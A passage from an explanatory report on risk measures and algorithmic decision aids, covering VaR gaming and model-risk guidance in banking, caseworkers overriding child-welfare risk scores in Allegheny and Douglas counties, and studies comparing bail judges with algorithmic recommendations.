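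Later models give more mixed results. Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg studied a market in which some investors manage their risk by VaR. Those investors usually made prices steadier, but in some cases they made extreme losses more likely. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2013) allowed prices to jump and found that the investor moved towards insuring the whole portfolio, which eased the problem Basak and Shapiro found. The harm from a VaR limit therefore depends on the kinds of price movement traders expect. None of these results comes from observing real traders, and the models don't include a bank that rewrites its risk model during a breach.

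In *The Emperor Has No Clothes* (2002), the economist Jon Danielsson makes the broader criticism that risk models treat prices as if they were unaffected by how traders respond to risk measures. If many banks use similar models, a fall in prices puts them over their risk limits together, they all sell, and prices fall further. Data from calm years, when banks behaved differently from one another, give little idea of how large that fall could be.

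Danielsson concludes that "a risk model breaks down when used for regulatory purposes". He also shows how a bank could use options to lower its VaR to a chosen figure while reducing its expected profit and increasing its exposure to severe losses. His conclusion is too strong if it means that VaR is useless to regulators, since a crude limit can stop the simplest kinds of excessive risk-taking. Still, his conclusion is a good reason not to treat a bank's compliance with the limit as evidence of safety.

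### Goodhart's law and three ways a measure fails

Danielsson presents his conclusion as a corollary of Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once the authorities rely on it to control something. He was writing about central banks' attempts to steer the economy by controlling the money supply, but people now apply the law to many other measures. A risk measure can fail in this way when people change the model, move the risk elsewhere, or act on something that merely accompanies the harm.

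Changing the model can lower the reported risk even when the positions stay the same. JPMorgan's new VaR model is the clearest example. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because people who want a lower number are naturally persuaded by arguments for it. The best check is to run the old and new models side by side for a few months and require an explanation of the difference for each position.

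People can also leave the model unchanged and move risk outside the range it measures by changing what they hold. All the risk in the rare-disaster position lies in the 1% of outcomes that VaR ignores. A bank could also shift risk to a period longer than a day, or to assets with no recent history of large losses. U.S. Bank's alert caps had a similar effect, since suspicious payments built up just below the threshold. Rerunning the old model would not find such risks. Somebody has to look outside the measure, for example by estimating how much the bank would lose if prices moved twice as far as they ever have.

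Changing something that accompanies a danger without causing it leaves the danger in place. Limit breaches usually mean that traders are taking too much risk, so a manager may want fewer of them. Raising the limit from $125 million to $140 million reduces breaches without reducing risk. A security team does something similar when it improves its average repair time by fixing hundreds of easy flaws. Managers can check whether an action would still reduce the loss if nobody were measuring anything.

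JPMorgan tried to lower its capital requirement by reducing its risk-weighted assets, a proxy for how much a bank could lose. Its traders added contracts that should have offset the old ones, but the offset depended on the two sets continuing to move together, and they did not do so closely enough. The larger portfolio then lost money on a scale that the smaller one could not have.

### Better measures and independent checks

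One remedy is to measure expected shortfall, which Rockafellar and Uryasev call conditional value at risk. It is the average loss in the worst outcomes, such as the worst 1%, which VaR ignores. For the rare-disaster position, that 1% consists of a 0.8% chance of losing $200 million and a 0.2% chance of gaining $1 million, so expected shortfall is 0.8 × $200 million − 0.2 × $1 million, or $159.8 million. For the position with small losses, it is $3 million. A $5 million limit on expected shortfall would allow this profitable position but forbid the rare-disaster one.

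Basak and Shapiro recommend a similar change, a limit based on the size of the expected loss instead of its probability. Under such a limit, the amount an investor would lose in a crash counts toward the limit. The Basel Committee, which writes international standards for bank capital, has also replaced VaR with expected shortfall in its standard for trading risk, although each country decides when and how to adopt it.

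The change matters most for lopsided risks. Rockafellar and Uryasev note that when losses follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, choosing by either measure gives the same portfolio. Expected shortfall is also hard to estimate, because it depends on the rarest events. With 500 days of data, the worst 1% is only five days, which don't include disasters that have not yet happened. Nor would expected shortfall have protected JPMorgan from its spreadsheet error, because a formula that halves every price movement roughly halves expected shortfall too.

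Using several risk measures at once makes it harder to satisfy all of them without reducing the risk. JPMorgan had several, and most of them gave a warning, but the bank had no rule about what to do when they disagreed. For example, if one measure fell by half while another doubled, it could have barred traders from adding to their positions until someone outside the office had explained why. More measures also bring more false alarms, and after 330 breaches in four months a manager may find it easy to ignore the next one. A bank is probably better protected by a few limits that always lead to action than by a dozen that staff can argue away.

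The other remedy is independent validation, in which people who did not build a model and do not profit from it test whether it works. For JPMorgan's model, a validator could have taken a single hazard rate, calculated its relative change by hand and compared the answer with the spreadsheet's. Validators also use back-testing, which compares past losses with the model's predictions. Over 250 trading days, losses should exceed a one-day 95% VaR about 12 or 13 times. If they exceed it 30 times, the model almost certainly understates the risk. But back-testing takes time and would not have exposed the rare-disaster position during its good years, so validators also have to examine how a model calculates risk.

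### What US regulators expect of models

US regulators had asked for this kind of checking before JPMorgan's losses. On 4 April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, on model risk, which is the danger of harm from decisions based on a wrong or misused model. The guidance asked banks to keep a list of their models, check that each one rested on sound reasoning, monitor it in use and compare its results with actual outcomes.

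The guidance's central idea was "effective challenge", meaning critical review by informed people who can get a model changed. Reviewers need expertise, enough separation from the developers to have no stake in the answer, and enough standing in the bank for managers to act on their objections. JPMorgan had a review group nine months after the guidance came out, but the group approved a model that it knew to be error prone, which shows that a bank can have a review procedure without effective challenge.

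On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC (the deposit insurer) replaced SR 11-7 after fifteen years. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, calls for a "risk-based approach" that fits each bank's size, complexity and use of models. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announces the same guidance to the banks the OCC supervises. The Federal Reserve expects the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. RiskTemplate (2026), a compliance vendor, says the earlier threshold was $1 billion and that the new guidance defines "model" more narrowly.

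The agencies withdrew several related documents on the same day. These included a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering and the OCC's 1997 guidance for examining credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). Banks that use such models now have one set of general principles instead of specific documents.

Supporters of the change can argue that the old approach wasted effort. A bank that documents a minor forecasting spreadsheet as thoroughly as its main trading model has less time for the trading model. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) describes the new approach as based on materiality, meaning how much a model matters to the bank. But somebody has to judge materiality before anything has gone wrong. In 2011, a VaR model for an office that invested spare deposits might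 have looked less important than the models of the bank's main trading business.

The revised guidance also gives examiners less to hold a bank to. According to FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models*, the guidance sets no enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements. SR 11-7 also lacked the force of law, but RiskTemplate describes its language as prescriptive, and insurers and financial technology firms copied it because nobody had written anything more concrete. A risk manager who wants to delay a convenient new model may find it harder to win the argument by citing a general principle than by citing a specific expectation.

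The new guidance covers only some AI models. The OCC's bulletin excludes generative and agentic AI models, which it calls "novel and rapidly evolving", as American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* reports. Generative models produce text or other content, and agentic ones carry out tasks with some independence. Other AI models are still covered, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. The guidance would cover a machine-learning model that scores payments for fraud. It would not cover a language model that reads the resulting alerts and recommends which to close, even if the same analyst sees both results.

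Banks must still meet their other legal duties despite the exclusion, and a bank can voluntarily apply the same checks to a language model. It could test the model on alerts that investigators have already decided, and repeat the test whenever the supplier updates the model. The agencies planned to ask the public for information on generative and agentic AI, and in July 2026 CRA still described that request as planned.

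## Child welfare: how call screeners use and override a risk score

When a child-welfare agency misjudges a report about a family, people outside the agency bear the harm, whereas JPMorgan itself bore most of the loss when it misjudged its own risk. Ignoring a true report may leave a child in danger, and acting on a false one puts a family through a needless and intrusive investigation.

In the United States, teachers, doctors, police officers and relatives report suspected abuse or neglect to telephone hotlines, which receive about four million calls a year (Grimon and Mills, 2025, *Better Together?*). Agencies can't visit every family, so call screeners have to decide within minutes which reports to investigate. Since August 2016, screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, have had a risk score to help them.

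### What the Allegheny tool predicts

State law requires the county to investigate every report that meets the legal definition of abuse. Screeners decide whether to investigate the remaining reports, which mostly allege neglect. Before 2016, screeners could look up a family's records in a county database but had little guidance on how to use them, and the county couldn't tell whether they had looked (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026, *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*).

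The Allegheny Family Screening Tool uses a model to estimate the chance that a court will order a child's removal from home within two years if the county investigates a report. The model uses data on everyone connected with the report, including parents, other children in the home and the alleged perpetrator. The data cover earlier reports to the agency, contact with courts, jails and other county services, and the child's birth record. Race is not one of the inputs.

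The tool converts each estimate into a score from 1 (lowest risk) to 20 (highest). The screener sees only the highest score among the children in the home, so a larger family has more chances of a high score.

The model uses a child's removal from home as a proxy for serious harm. Grimon and Mills explain that the developers of a similar tool in Colorado chose removal because it was one of the firmer signs of severe concern in an agency's own records. But removal also depends on decisions by caseworkers and a court. Some harmed children are never removed, and if officials have removed children from one kind of family too readily, the model will give such families high scores. Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, a public account of the software, describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years", although the model predicts removal.

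If a report scores above 17 and at least one of the children is 16 or younger, the screener sees a high-risk notice instead of the score. Investigation is then the default, and a supervisor has to approve any decision not to investigate. The tool also recommends against investigating some low-scoring reports about older children, but screeners can ignore that advice without approval. For all other reports, they see the score and decide whether to investigate. The investigators who later visit the family don't see the score.

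*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) reports that the first version of the tool flagged 29.3% of the children in discretionary reports for investigation by default. Supervisors overrode that default for 21.0% of the flagged children and declined to investigate. The county used this version until November 2018. It also predicted whether someone would report the child again, and its inputs included public assistance records.

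### Decisions made on faulty scores

Until December 2017, the tool sometimes showed the wrong score because some database queries wrongly returned zeros for parts of a family's history. The score shown was usually right or close to right, but in some cases it was far too low or too high.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this fault to study whether screeners follow a bad score, which would be unethical to test deliberately. They recalculated the scores the tool should have shown and compared them with what screeners saw and did. Their data cover 11,802 reports from 2015 to 2017 in which screeners had a choice.

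The tool changed which reports screeners investigated. The overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%, probably because the agency investigates as many reports as its resources allow. Among children whose correct score called for investigation by default, the rate rose from 58% to 71%.

Yet screeners relied on more than the displayed score. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and only about 30% of the others. They investigated 66% of the cases that the tool flagged for default investigation and 57% of those it flagged by mistake, although a supervisor had to approve each decision not to investigate.

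Later decisions by caseworkers suggest that the screeners had good reasons. The caseworkers had visited the families and had not seen the scores. Among investigated cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they offered services in more than half of those whose scores were understated and in 15% of the rest.

There is weaker evidence that screeners corrected scores that were too high. Below the top band, they showed little sign of doing so. They chose to investigate 57% of wrongly flagged cases, still well above the overall rate of 45%. The flag may have made screeners more likely to investigate, or those families may have looked riskier than average.

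De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest two reasons why screeners could correct the scores. Screeners still had the information from the call and the original records, which showed the history that the faulty queries had missed. They had also learned to do the job without a score. Staff who have always worked with a score may find it harder to work without one. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of call screeners' experience, advises agencies with high staff turnover to consider how to preserve what experienced workers know.

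The screeners apparently never identified the fault. They saw a score without its inputs, so they could not easily notice that the inputs contained false zeros. They could override wrong scores in individual cases, but the county also needed someone to check the tool's live data against the records.

### Racial gaps with and without the workers

About 13.5% of Allegheny County's residents are Black, but more than half of the reports to its child-welfare agency involve a Black child. Screeners have also been more likely to investigate those reports. Two studies seem to conflict over whether the workers or the tool narrowed this gap.

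Because the county has never let the tool decide alone, Cheng and colleagues compared the workers' decisions with a hypothetical rule that every child scoring 15 or more would be investigated. They chose 15 because the tool labelled such scores "high risk" and because the rule would have led to about as many investigations as the workers' decisions did.

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
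|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool (January 2015 to July 2016) | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 points |
| Workers with the tool (August 2016 to May 2018) | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 points |
| The tool alone, same period (hypothetical) | 71% | 51% | 20 points |

The tool alone would have produced a gap more than twice as large as the actual one. Using a threshold of 15 makes the workers look somewhat better by comparison, since the tool's gap is larger at only one other threshold from 10 to 20. But the workers' gap was smaller than the tool's at every threshold in that range.

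Workers narrowed the gap without always siding with Black families. They declined to investigate 22% of Black children whom the rule would have selected, but investigated another 13% whom it would have passed over. Cheng and colleagues also watched and interviewed 13 screeners and supervisors, who said they weighed the whole situation and allowed for the tool's limits. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a GroupLens summary by the same researchers, quotes one worker dismissing a prison term from ten years earlier because it "has nothing to do with what's going on today".

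The workers' decisions produced a smaller gap, but the tool alone was better at predicting the outcomes it was built to predict. Cheng and colleagues argue that this does not prove the workers' decisions were worse, because the workers were trying to achieve something different. It is also impossible to observe what an investigation would have led to in a family that the county never visited.

Rittenhouse and colleagues used 79,725 neglect reports from 2010 to 2019 to compare the county before and after it began using the tool. Before the tool, screeners were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report if it involved a Black child. Afterwards, the gap fell by 3.3 points, or 31%. Among reports with the same score and similar details, it fell by about half, from 6.4 points to 3.3.

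The gap in removals also narrowed. Reports involving Black children had been about 3.5 percentage points more likely to lead to a removal within three months, and this difference fell by 1.7 points. This result is less certain than the one for investigations and is statistically significant only at the 10% level. To separate the tool's effect from other changes in the county, Rittenhouse and colleagues used abuse reports as a comparison group, because the county investigates all of them whatever their score.

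The two studies can both be right because they make different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared the decisions of workers using the tool with an estimate of what the tool would have done alone. Rittenhouse and colleagues estimated the effect of giving workers the tool. Workers using the tool had a smaller gap than either the tool alone or workers without it.

This can happen in a hypothetical county that receives 100 reports about Black families and 100 about white families, where 40 of the Black families and 20 of the white families have high scores. Without the tool, workers investigate 70% of the high-scoring Black families, 50% of the high-scoring white families and 40% of the other families. After the county makes investigation the default for high scores, workers investigate 75% of the high-scoring families of each race and still 40% of the others.

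| Invented county | Black families investigated | White families investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone (every high-scoring family) | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Workers alone | 52 | 42 | 10 |
| Workers with the tool | 54 | 47 | 7 |

Used alone, the tool produces a large racial gap because more Black families have high scores. Workers deciding without it also produce a gap, partly because they treat high-scoring families differently by race. The default removes that difference in treatment, while workers' judgement keeps decisions from depending entirely on the score.

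In Allegheny County, too, the largest change came among reports scoring 18 to 20, where investigation was usually the default. The gap for these reports fell by 6 points, or 65%. Rittenhouse and colleagues also found that individual screeners differed less from one another after the county introduced the tool.

The gap in the invented example narrows because workers investigate more families of both races, and five of the seven extra families are white. NCCPR (2019), a group that campaigns against needless intervention in families, objected that the county had reduced the disparity in its early results in a similar way, by opening cases on more white families. According to the Pulitzer Center, Logan Stapleton, a co-author of the Cheng study, told the Associated Press that the tool was "not decreasing the impact among Black families".

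Cheng's figures support this objection, since the share of Black children investigated rose by about nine percentage points after screeners began using the tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues, who selected their cases differently, found that the share fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children.

Investigating more white families is progress only if their children needed help. Rittenhouse and colleagues counted a report as missed if the county did not investigate and a child entered foster care within six months. The share of missed reports fell from 1.5% to 1.2% for white families and from 3.0% to 2.7% for Black families. Investigations that confirmed no allegation also became less common for both groups. In the highest score band, however, more investigations ended without a child entering foster care.

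One reason for caution about these results is that Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan built the tool under contract to the county, as they disclose. A comparison over time can also reflect other changes that affected Black and white families differently. The narrower gap lasted among high-scoring reports, but the overall gap in investigations widened again in later years.

### How teams in Douglas County explained disagreement

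Decision records show what workers chose, but not the discussion that led to the choice. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of team meetings recorded in Douglas County, Colorado, soon after the county introduced its own tool, the Douglas County Decision Aide. The transcripts cover 207 reports from 41 meetings, and the county had randomly assigned some of those reports to teams that could see a score.

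The Douglas tool also predicts removal within two years on a scale of 1 to 20. A score below 9 meant a less than 5% chance of removal, and a score of 20 meant a 35% chance. Teams read the family's history and the new report, discussed the case and reached an initial view before they looked at the score.

When the score matched their view, workers accepted it without question. They found middling scores useless, and one called a 12 "a very neutral number for me". The screen also showed the percentage of children removed at each score, but the teams discussed only the number from 1 to 20, which is a rank and doesn't show whether the danger justifies a visit.

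The teams paid more attention to very high and very low scores, but seldom changed their minds. When a score surprised them, they usually explained it by something the tool could not know or had weighed badly:

- **Old history:** the tool knew about past reports but not about the new allegation, a recent divorce or a parent who had just stopped taking medication.
- **Particular risk factors:** workers suspected that the tool gave too much weight to matters such as a parent's drinking, even when nothing linked it to a present danger.
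- **Missing context:** workers knew which callers they trusted, who was living with the child and whether a social worker was already visiting.

Many of these were good reasons for an override, since the tool had no information about the new allegation. Others were based on mistaken beliefs about the tool. Workers often assumed that a parent's criminal record would raise the score, but the Douglas tool didn't use such records. Staff had received three hours of training, yet some admitted that they hadn't read the materials or didn't know which data the tool used.

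Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision. In one, a team had decided against investigating an allegation of physical abuse. After seeing a score of 16, a worker pointed out that nobody had ruled out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. In the other, a score of 20 led the team to alert colleagues who were already handling another report about the child. Across the sample, a report's score was not significantly linked to the team's decision.

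Looking at the score last keeps workers from simply copying it, but may also make them too quick to dismiss it, because a team that has already agreed on an answer has a reason to defend it. The study can't show how much the order mattered. It covers one county in the tool's early days, and the workers knew researchers were recording them. They mostly treated the tool as a second opinion they were free to reject, and did not seem hostile to it.

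### A randomised trial with hospital records

Grimon and Mills found that a risk score can be useful even if workers rarely follow it. They tested a tool similar to Douglas County's in another large Colorado county, in a trial that ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. A computer randomly decided whether the team discussing a household could see its scores, and that decision still applied if someone reported the household again.

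Teams of about five people heard the new allegation, looked up the score and then talked until they agreed. They were free to ignore the score, and their notes show that they consulted it in at least 73% of the cases where they could.

Grimon and Mills judged the tool by statewide hospital records, which the agency did not control, rather than by later removals. They counted six kinds of visit that doctors and researchers associate with abuse or neglect. They started counting 30 days after the first report because an investigation can itself lead to medical care.

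| Type of hospital visit | Visits per child without the tool | Change with the tool | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority admission | 0.543 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Injury | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 0.137 | −12% | 0.335 |
| Exposure to drugs or other substances | 0.079 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Intentional injury | 0.015 | −34% | 0.142 |
| Confirmed maltreatment | 0.012 | −16% | 0.585 |

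The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the tool had no effect, and researchers commonly want it below 0.05. None of the six results is below 0.05 on its own. All six are in the same direction, but they are not independent, because one visit can count under several headings. An index that combines them fell by 0.05 standard deviations, with a p-value of 0.046. The best estimate for injuries is about one fewer hospital visit for every 30 children.

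Teams with the tool seem to have achieved this by choosing better which children to investigate within each level of risk. They didn't investigate more families overall, or high-scoring children more often, than teams without it. The children they decided not to investigate went on to have less harm on the index than similar children in the other group. Among the children they did investigate, caseworkers found injuries in about 11%, compared with 6% without the tool.

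The teams' notes offer a possible explanation. With the score available, workers more often mentioned siblings, custody and what had changed recently. The score summed up a long history in one number, which may have left workers more time to consider the new allegation. Nearly all of the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where workers noted uncertainty.

A high score also doesn't show that another visit would help. The county had already investigated 30% of the highest-scoring children within the previous year. A lower-scoring child with a new injury might gain more from a visit. Grimon and Mills estimate that teams using the tool did better than they would have by simply investigating the children with the highest scores. Their estimate relies on statistical modelling because the county could not legally or practically let the algorithm decide alone.

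The trial also suggests that the tool reduced needless investigations of Black children. Without the tool, Black children with below-average scores were 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other children with similar scores, but the rates were about the same when it was used. The trial included only 170 Black children, however, and some of the groups compared may have had as few as 23.

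The hospital results are the best evidence that such a tool can help children, but they come from one county and are barely statistically significant. The trial is also part of a research programme that Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein lead. The trial found no clear effect on removals or repeat reports, although it was too small to rule one out. A county that tracked only the outcome its model predicts might therefore have concluded that the tool had no effect.

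### Poverty, disability and a lawsuit

The ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?* reports that agencies in at least 11 US states use predictive tools in child welfare. Rittenhouse and colleagues note that Oregon stopped using one such tool and California abandoned plans for another, partly over fears about racial equity.

Critics object first to the source of the data. Ho and Burke, of the Associated Press, report the concern that tools built on data largely about poor people can be discriminatory. Two families with the same problem can get different scores because a parent who gets addiction treatment through a public programme may leave a record that the county can use, while one who pays a private clinic may not.

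Overrides can correct only part of this bias. A screener can discount an old record in a poor family's file, but can't see what is missing from a richer family's file. In 2018 the county dropped public assistance from the inputs, which removed one direct sign of poverty, but it kept records from jails, courts and other public services.

Disability raises a similar problem. The American Civil Liberties Union audited the Allegheny tool in 2023 and found that mental health and addiction records raise scores, according to the National Federation of the Blind's *Disability Rights & the Family Regulation System* (2026). In interviews with the ABA Journal, the legal scholars Robyn Powell and Sarah Lorr objected both to the data such tools use and to the outcome they usually predict, a child's removal from home. If courts have removed children too readily from disabled parents, a model that predicts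 removals accurately can still repeat the injustice.

Allegheny County told Ho and Burke that it had used data linked to disability because the data help to predict removal. This addresses concerns about accuracy but doesn't show that removal is the right thing to predict, which critics also question. The county's broader defence is that the tool supports professional judgement and doesn't replace it. It also cites years of preparation, two outside evaluations and an independent ethical review. The review found the tool appropriate mainly because it was more accurate than earlier methods. De-Arteaga and colleagues, and Cheng and colleagues, praise the county for giving researchers access to its data, including the data that exposed the faulty scores.

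Ho and Burke report that federal civil rights lawyers have considered how the tool might affect disabled people. The best-known case involves Andrew and Lauren Hackney, who both have intellectual disabilities. According to Ward (2024), they took their seven-month-old daughter to a doctor in 2021 because she was refusing her bottle. The doctor found that she was dehydrated and recommended a hospital evaluation. Within weeks the county began an investigation, and later it placed the baby with foster parents.

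Youth Today reports that the Hackneys and their lawyer believe the tool may have flagged them because of their disabilities. In 2024 the couple sued the county and several caseworkers and supervisors in federal court for disability discrimination. The complaint accuses the agency of giving courts misleading evidence about the couple's ability to care for their daughter and of keeping them from services they needed, according to the Pittsburgh television station WPXI, which has since reported that the case can go forward.

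Those accusations concern what officials did after the investigation began, when the caseworkers would not have seen a score. Even if the tool flagged the family, it could have influenced only the decision to investigate. The Hackneys could therefore win their case without the court deciding whether a county may use disability-related records to score parents.

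## Bail: whether judges improve on the score when they depart from it

Child-welfare screeners often had good reasons to override a score, but it is hard to prove that their overrides led to better outcomes. Researchers have tested this more directly in American bail courts, where judges decide what happens to people between arrest and trial.

### From score to recommendation

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) gives a judge three results. Two are scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk that a defendant will miss a court date and one for the risk of a new crime. The third is a yes-or-no flag for new violent crime. A formula produces all three from the defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history, and it doesn't use race or gender. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Triage Score* that the scoring is the same everywhere, but each jurisdiction has its own framework for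 turning scores into a recommendation. Two people with identical scores can therefore get different recommendations in different counties.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large mid-Atlantic city that built its own tool. The tool adds up points for facts such as earlier arrests and converts the totals into risk scores. It recommends detention for anyone with the top score for new crime, about 16% of cases, and some form of release for everyone else. Judges can depart from the recommendation for any reason. They released 54% of the people the tool recommended detaining and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing.

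### The outcomes nobody sees

Suppose a judge detains a man whom the tool recommended releasing. The override was right if he would have fled, but he was jailed for nothing if he would have come to court. Nobody can find out which, because he was not released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, in which the judge's decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe.

Looking only at released defendants doesn't solve the problem. A judge who releases some high-scoring people presumably picks the ones who seem most reliable, so their behaviour is a poor guide to what the high-scoring people who stayed in jail would have done. Angelova and colleagues tried assuming that none of the detained defendants would have missed court or committed a crime, and then that all of them would have. This still left a range of 0% to 98% for the share of judges who did worse than the tool.

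Two better approaches are to compare judges who release different shares of similar defendants and to randomly choose which cases come with a score.

### Comparing strict and lenient judges

Angelova and colleagues used the first approach on 37,855 cases that 62 judges heard between October 2016 and March 2020. The court runs day and night, and judges work in shifts. Which judge a defendant gets is close to random among people arrested at about the same time, so each judge sees a similar mix of defendants.

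Lenient judges can therefore provide some of the outcomes missing for strict ones. A judge who released everybody would reveal the misconduct rate (missing a court date or being arrested again) for all defendants. Some judges released more than 95%. The researchers drew a line through the judges' release and misconduct rates, extended it to a release rate of 100%, and estimated that 14.7% of all defendants would commit misconduct if released. They repeated this for defendants who scored below various thresholds. For the 84.5% of defendants whom the tool recommended releasing, the estimate was 13.8%.

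They could then compare each judge with the tool at that judge's own release rate. Suppose a judge releases 84.5% of defendants, and 16% of those released commit misconduct. If the tool had chosen the same number of people to release, the misconduct rate would have been 13.8%, and if they had been chosen at random, it would have been 14.7%, so this judge did worse than both. Because the release rates match, the comparison measures how well judges rank defendants by risk, not how strict they are. A judge who detains more people than the tool recommends, but ranks them in the same order, does as well as the tool.

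By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the tool and 10% did better. About 69% did worse than a lottery. The version Angelova and colleagues later published in the *Review of Economic Studies* gives the same 90% and 10%. On average, the judges' departures from the tool raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points.

The misconduct rate among defendants the judges released was 15.9%, higher than the 14.7% estimated for all defendants. Releasing everyone would apparently have lowered the rate, but total misconduct would have risen because the judges released only 83% of defendants. About 13 of every 100 defendants committed misconduct under the judges' decisions, compared with an estimated 15 if all had been released.

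The 69% figure is much less certain than the 90%. Its standard error is 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly 100%. The data also can't reliably show how well any particular judge performed. But the differences between judges weren't just luck, because judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half too.

### What the better judges did differently

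Angelova and colleagues put every judge with at least a 90% probability of doing worse than the tool in a weaker group and the rest in a stronger group. The stronger group therefore probably included some judges who also did slightly worse than the tool.

Both groups overrode the tool about equally often and for defendants with similar scores and records, so a court couldn't have found its best judges by looking at override rates. Years of experience, gender, race and political party made no clear difference to which group a judge was in, but former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely than other judges to be in the stronger group.

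Stronger and weaker judges seem to differ mainly in how they used information that the tool lacked. Weaker judges were more reluctant to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact was a strong predictor of misconduct. They gave too little weight to warnings from court staff that did predict it. They also set money bail more often, without being told what the defendant could afford. Stronger judges more often ordered supervision or drug and alcohol conditions. These conditions may have prevented some misconduct, so part of the stronger judges' advantage may have come from choosing better conditions rather than from predicting better.

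Weaker judges also reacted more to shocking cases. After hearing the case of someone accused of committing a homicide or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release, weaker judges' release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 points over the next four shifts, while stronger judges' rate barely changed. Across all judges, the rate fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by less than one point for white defendants. Release rates soon returned to normal and misconduct hardly changed, which suggests that the judges had overreacted rather than learned something useful.

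Twenty-eight of the judges also answered a survey about how they decided whether to set money bail. Judges who performed better reported giving less weight to race and more to mental health, drug use and the defendant's finances.

### A randomised trial in Dane County

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, took the second approach in Dane County, Wisconsin. They randomly assigned whether the judge in each case would see the PSA's scores and recommendation. The judge then chose between cash bail, which a defendant must deposit with the court to go free, and a signature bond, which requires no deposit. The study covers 1,891 first arrests.

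A 2024 version of the paper by Ben-Michael and colleagues shows how often the judge's decision matched the PSA's recommendation.

| Judge's decision | PSA hidden (943 cases) | PSA shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, as recommended | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Cash bail, as recommended | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Signature bond against a recommendation of cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Cash bail against a recommendation of a signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |

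Showing judges the PSA raised agreement from about 70% to 75.5% but hardly changed the overall use of cash bail, which was 25.2% without the PSA and 25.6% with it.

The random split makes it possible to compare decisions made with and without the score despite the missing outcomes. Suppose each group contains 1,000 similar defendants. Without the score, 600 people get a signature bond and commit no new crime. With the score, 620 do. Nobody knows how many people in each group would have committed no new crime if all had received a signature bond, but the random split makes that number about the same in both. With the score, judges must therefore have imposed unnecessary cash bail on about 20 fewer people.

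In the real trial, seeing the PSA did not significantly change the judge's accuracy. The judge imposed unnecessary cash bail, and gave signature bonds to people who then committed a new crime, about as often with the PSA as without it.

The PSA never made decisions alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated the range of results possible if judges had always followed it. Doing so would have led to substantially more unnecessary cash bail without clearly reducing the number of signature bonds followed by a new crime. The total number of mistakes would have been clearly higher only for non-white defendants.

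Whether the judge or the PSA alone did better depends on how bad each mistake is. The judge was clearly better if unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond followed by a new crime. Below that ratio, the data don't show which was better. So someone who thinks a new crime of any kind is worse than unnecessary bail can't conclude from the main result that the judge did better. In the 2024 version, the threshold was 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for violent crime.

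Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model, and asked it to make the bail decisions. It too was harsher than the judge, and would have imposed unnecessary bail more often. Llama 3 is old by late 2026, so this result is weak evidence of how current models would do.

The data are interim, cover about 40% of the trial's cases, and may come from very few judges. According to *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025), an earlier analysis of the trial looked at only one judge, and the newer study uses a slightly updated version of the same data.

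### Why the two results differ

Angelova and colleagues found that most judges do worse than an algorithm, while Ben-Michael and colleagues found that an algorithm would do worse than a judge in Dane County. The results conflict less than they seem to, mainly because only the first study compared judge and tool at the same level of strictness. In the second study, the PSA recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, but the judge set it in 25%. A stricter rule will usually lead to more unnecessary bail, even if it ranks defendants by risk more accurately.

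For example, suppose that 250 of 1,000 defendants would commit a new crime if released without bail.

| Invented court | Cash bail | Unnecessary cash bail | No bail, then a new crime | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 250 | 160 | 160 | 320 |
| Tool at the court's threshold | 360 | 220 | 110 | 330 |
| Tool at the judge's level of strictness | 250 | 145 | 145 | 290 |

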